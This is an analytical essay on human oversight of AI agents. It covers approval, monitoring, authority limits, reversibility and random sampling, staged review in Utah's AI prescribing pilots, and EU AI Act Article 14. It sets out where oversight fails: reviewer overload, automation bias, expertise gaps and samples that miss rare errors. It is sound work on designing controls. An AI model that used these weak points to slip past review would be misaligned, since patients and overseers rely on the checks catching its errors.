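**Approval** is the only human check on this list that can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it takes many reviewers. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need more than 200 reviewers. If people approved only irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, two reviewers would be enough. The firm would first have to identify the irreversible actions correctly, which is hard when a routine task can end up deleting a database.

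Monitoring needs fewer people because they step in only when something looks wrong. Suppose one person watches 50 agents, and each needs attention 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need attention at once about 9% of the time. With 200 agents, that rises to about 60%. A kill switch helps only if the person notices the problem in time and knows when to use it. Monitoring suits a narrow system better because its normal behaviour is easier to define. An unusually large order from a trading program is a clear warning, whereas a general agent's task may legitimately require something the agent has never done before.

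Limits on a system's authority don't depend on anyone's attention, so they don't weaken as the system takes more actions, provided they cap the total as well as each action. A narrow program may need only one or two limits, but a general agent that can send messages, spend money and change files needs a limit for each, and its operator may overlook one.

Making an agent's actions reversible gives people time to find mistakes. A firm could hold payments for 24 hours, or move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. Undoing mistakes becomes harder as volume grows, because other people and programs act on the wrong information before anyone corrects it. If an agent changes 10,000 customer records and staff then update half of them, restoring yesterday's copy would also erase the staff's work. Backups can also fail, and some harm can't be undone at all, such as an injury or the release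 of a secret.

Random samples are good for measuring error rates. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, whether the system took 30,000 actions or 3 million. But a rate just below 1% would mean nearly 300 errors in the first case and nearly 30,000 in the second, so sampling becomes a worse way to protect each person affected as the number of actions grows.

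These methods work better together. A firm could cap what an agent can spend, make its file changes reversible, require approval for the few dangerous actions that remain, and review a sample of everything else. The reviewers would then have fewer decisions to make, and the mistakes they missed would usually do less harm.

### Reviewing a general system

A person reviewing a narrow system needs to know one subject. A general agent might draft a contract, change a database and answer a question about medication, and few people can judge all three. A reviewer who knows only law could miss a dangerous drug dose, especially if the answer is well written.

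Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in their own field and 20% in other fields. If all of a narrow system's work is in that field, they catch 90% of its errors. If only a third of a general system's work is, they catch about 43%. Assume that both systems make one harmful error per 1,000 actions:

| Errors that get through per 1,000 actions | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 | 1 |
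| One reviewer | 0.10 | 0.57 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the general system is no more dangerous than the narrow one when both run alone, but nearly six times as dangerous when the same person reviews both. Generality can therefore matter most when autonomy is low, contrary to the idea that the two are especially dangerous together. The effect would appear whenever a reviewer is less able to judge unfamiliar work.

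A firm could instead send each action to a specialist, but that would restore the 90% only if the firm employed enough specialists and sorted the actions correctly. Some mistakes also involve several fields. A database administrator might approve a technically correct change without realising that it breaks a privacy law.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing an AI system that gains autonomy in steps while its task stays narrow. In October 2026, the state allowed the system, from the company Nolla Health, to write first-time prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). That excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

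Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians will review the prescriptions in three stages. If each patient gets one prescription and the reviewers find no harmful errors, the rule of three shows how much each stage can establish:

| Patients | What a physician does | What the check can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription beforehand | Can prevent harm; a clean record suggests an error rate below 3% |
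| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Can correct treatment; a clean record for all 500 suggests a rate below 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Can detect common errors |

These stages would probably expose frequent mistakes but are much less likely to expose rare ones. If the system made one harmful error per 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance that none occurred among the first 500 patients.

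The weekly samples have the same weakness. Suppose the system later writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50. At one harmful error a week, the physician would take about 20 weeks on average to see the first. But if a faulty software update raised the error rate to 5%, the first weekly sample after the update would have a 92% chance of including at least one error. A major update would also make the earlier record less informative, so it would make sense to bring back approval temporarily.

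Another Utah pilot, with a company called Legion, sets numerical targets for moving between stages of review. Legion's system handles prescription renewals and passes patients to a clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before the system acts on them, and must agree with it in more than 98% of cases. A physician reviews the next 1,000 after the system has acted, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

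A system could fairly easily meet the first target by luck. If physicians disagreed with 2% of its decisions, it would have about a 44% chance of passing. It would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the second target, because that test covers 1,000 cases, but by the end of it about 20 disputed decisions could have reached patients.

Agreement between physicians and the system is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a disagreement might concern anything from a trivial choice to a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians who see the system's decision first may agree too readily. A better test would have them decide before seeing it, at least in some cases.

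Staged autonomy has been controversial in Utah. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about a third pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. It was concerned that the system would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that reviewers scored any disagreement for risk. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are encouraging, but they come from a period when physicians approved every renewal, so they can't show how much harm will occur once physicians stop.

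The approach would be hard to copy for a general system. An AI doctor that treated 100 different conditions would need 50,000 reviewed patients to provide as much evidence for each condition as Nolla's first 500 provide for acne. That number would be lower if skill at one condition carried over to others, but someone would have to show that it did. The limit on treatments would also protect patients less, because many conditions require drugs that are dangerous if a doctor chooses the wrong one.

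### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Article 14 also lists what overseers should be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The evidence supports some items better than others:

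| What overseers should be able to do | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Training can help, but people need alarms to notice rare faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Weak; knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Mixed; explanations can help or increase over-reliance |
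| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Useful if they can disagree without being punished |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | Useful if they notice in time and the harm develops slowly |

Training people to understand AI can also backfire. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it more, while those who knew a lot distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate.

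Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. ETS used almost the same safeguard by having two listeners check each voice match. However, a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on the same misleading recordings.

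The Act separately requires firms that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would help with the problem of expertise, although a firm that uses a general agent may need several overseers.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but the technical standards that support it could require firms to measure that share. A firm might plant 100 known errors among ordinary cases before deploying a system. If its overseers caught 40, the firm would know that it needed limits, reversible actions or some other safeguard against errors like the 60 they missed.
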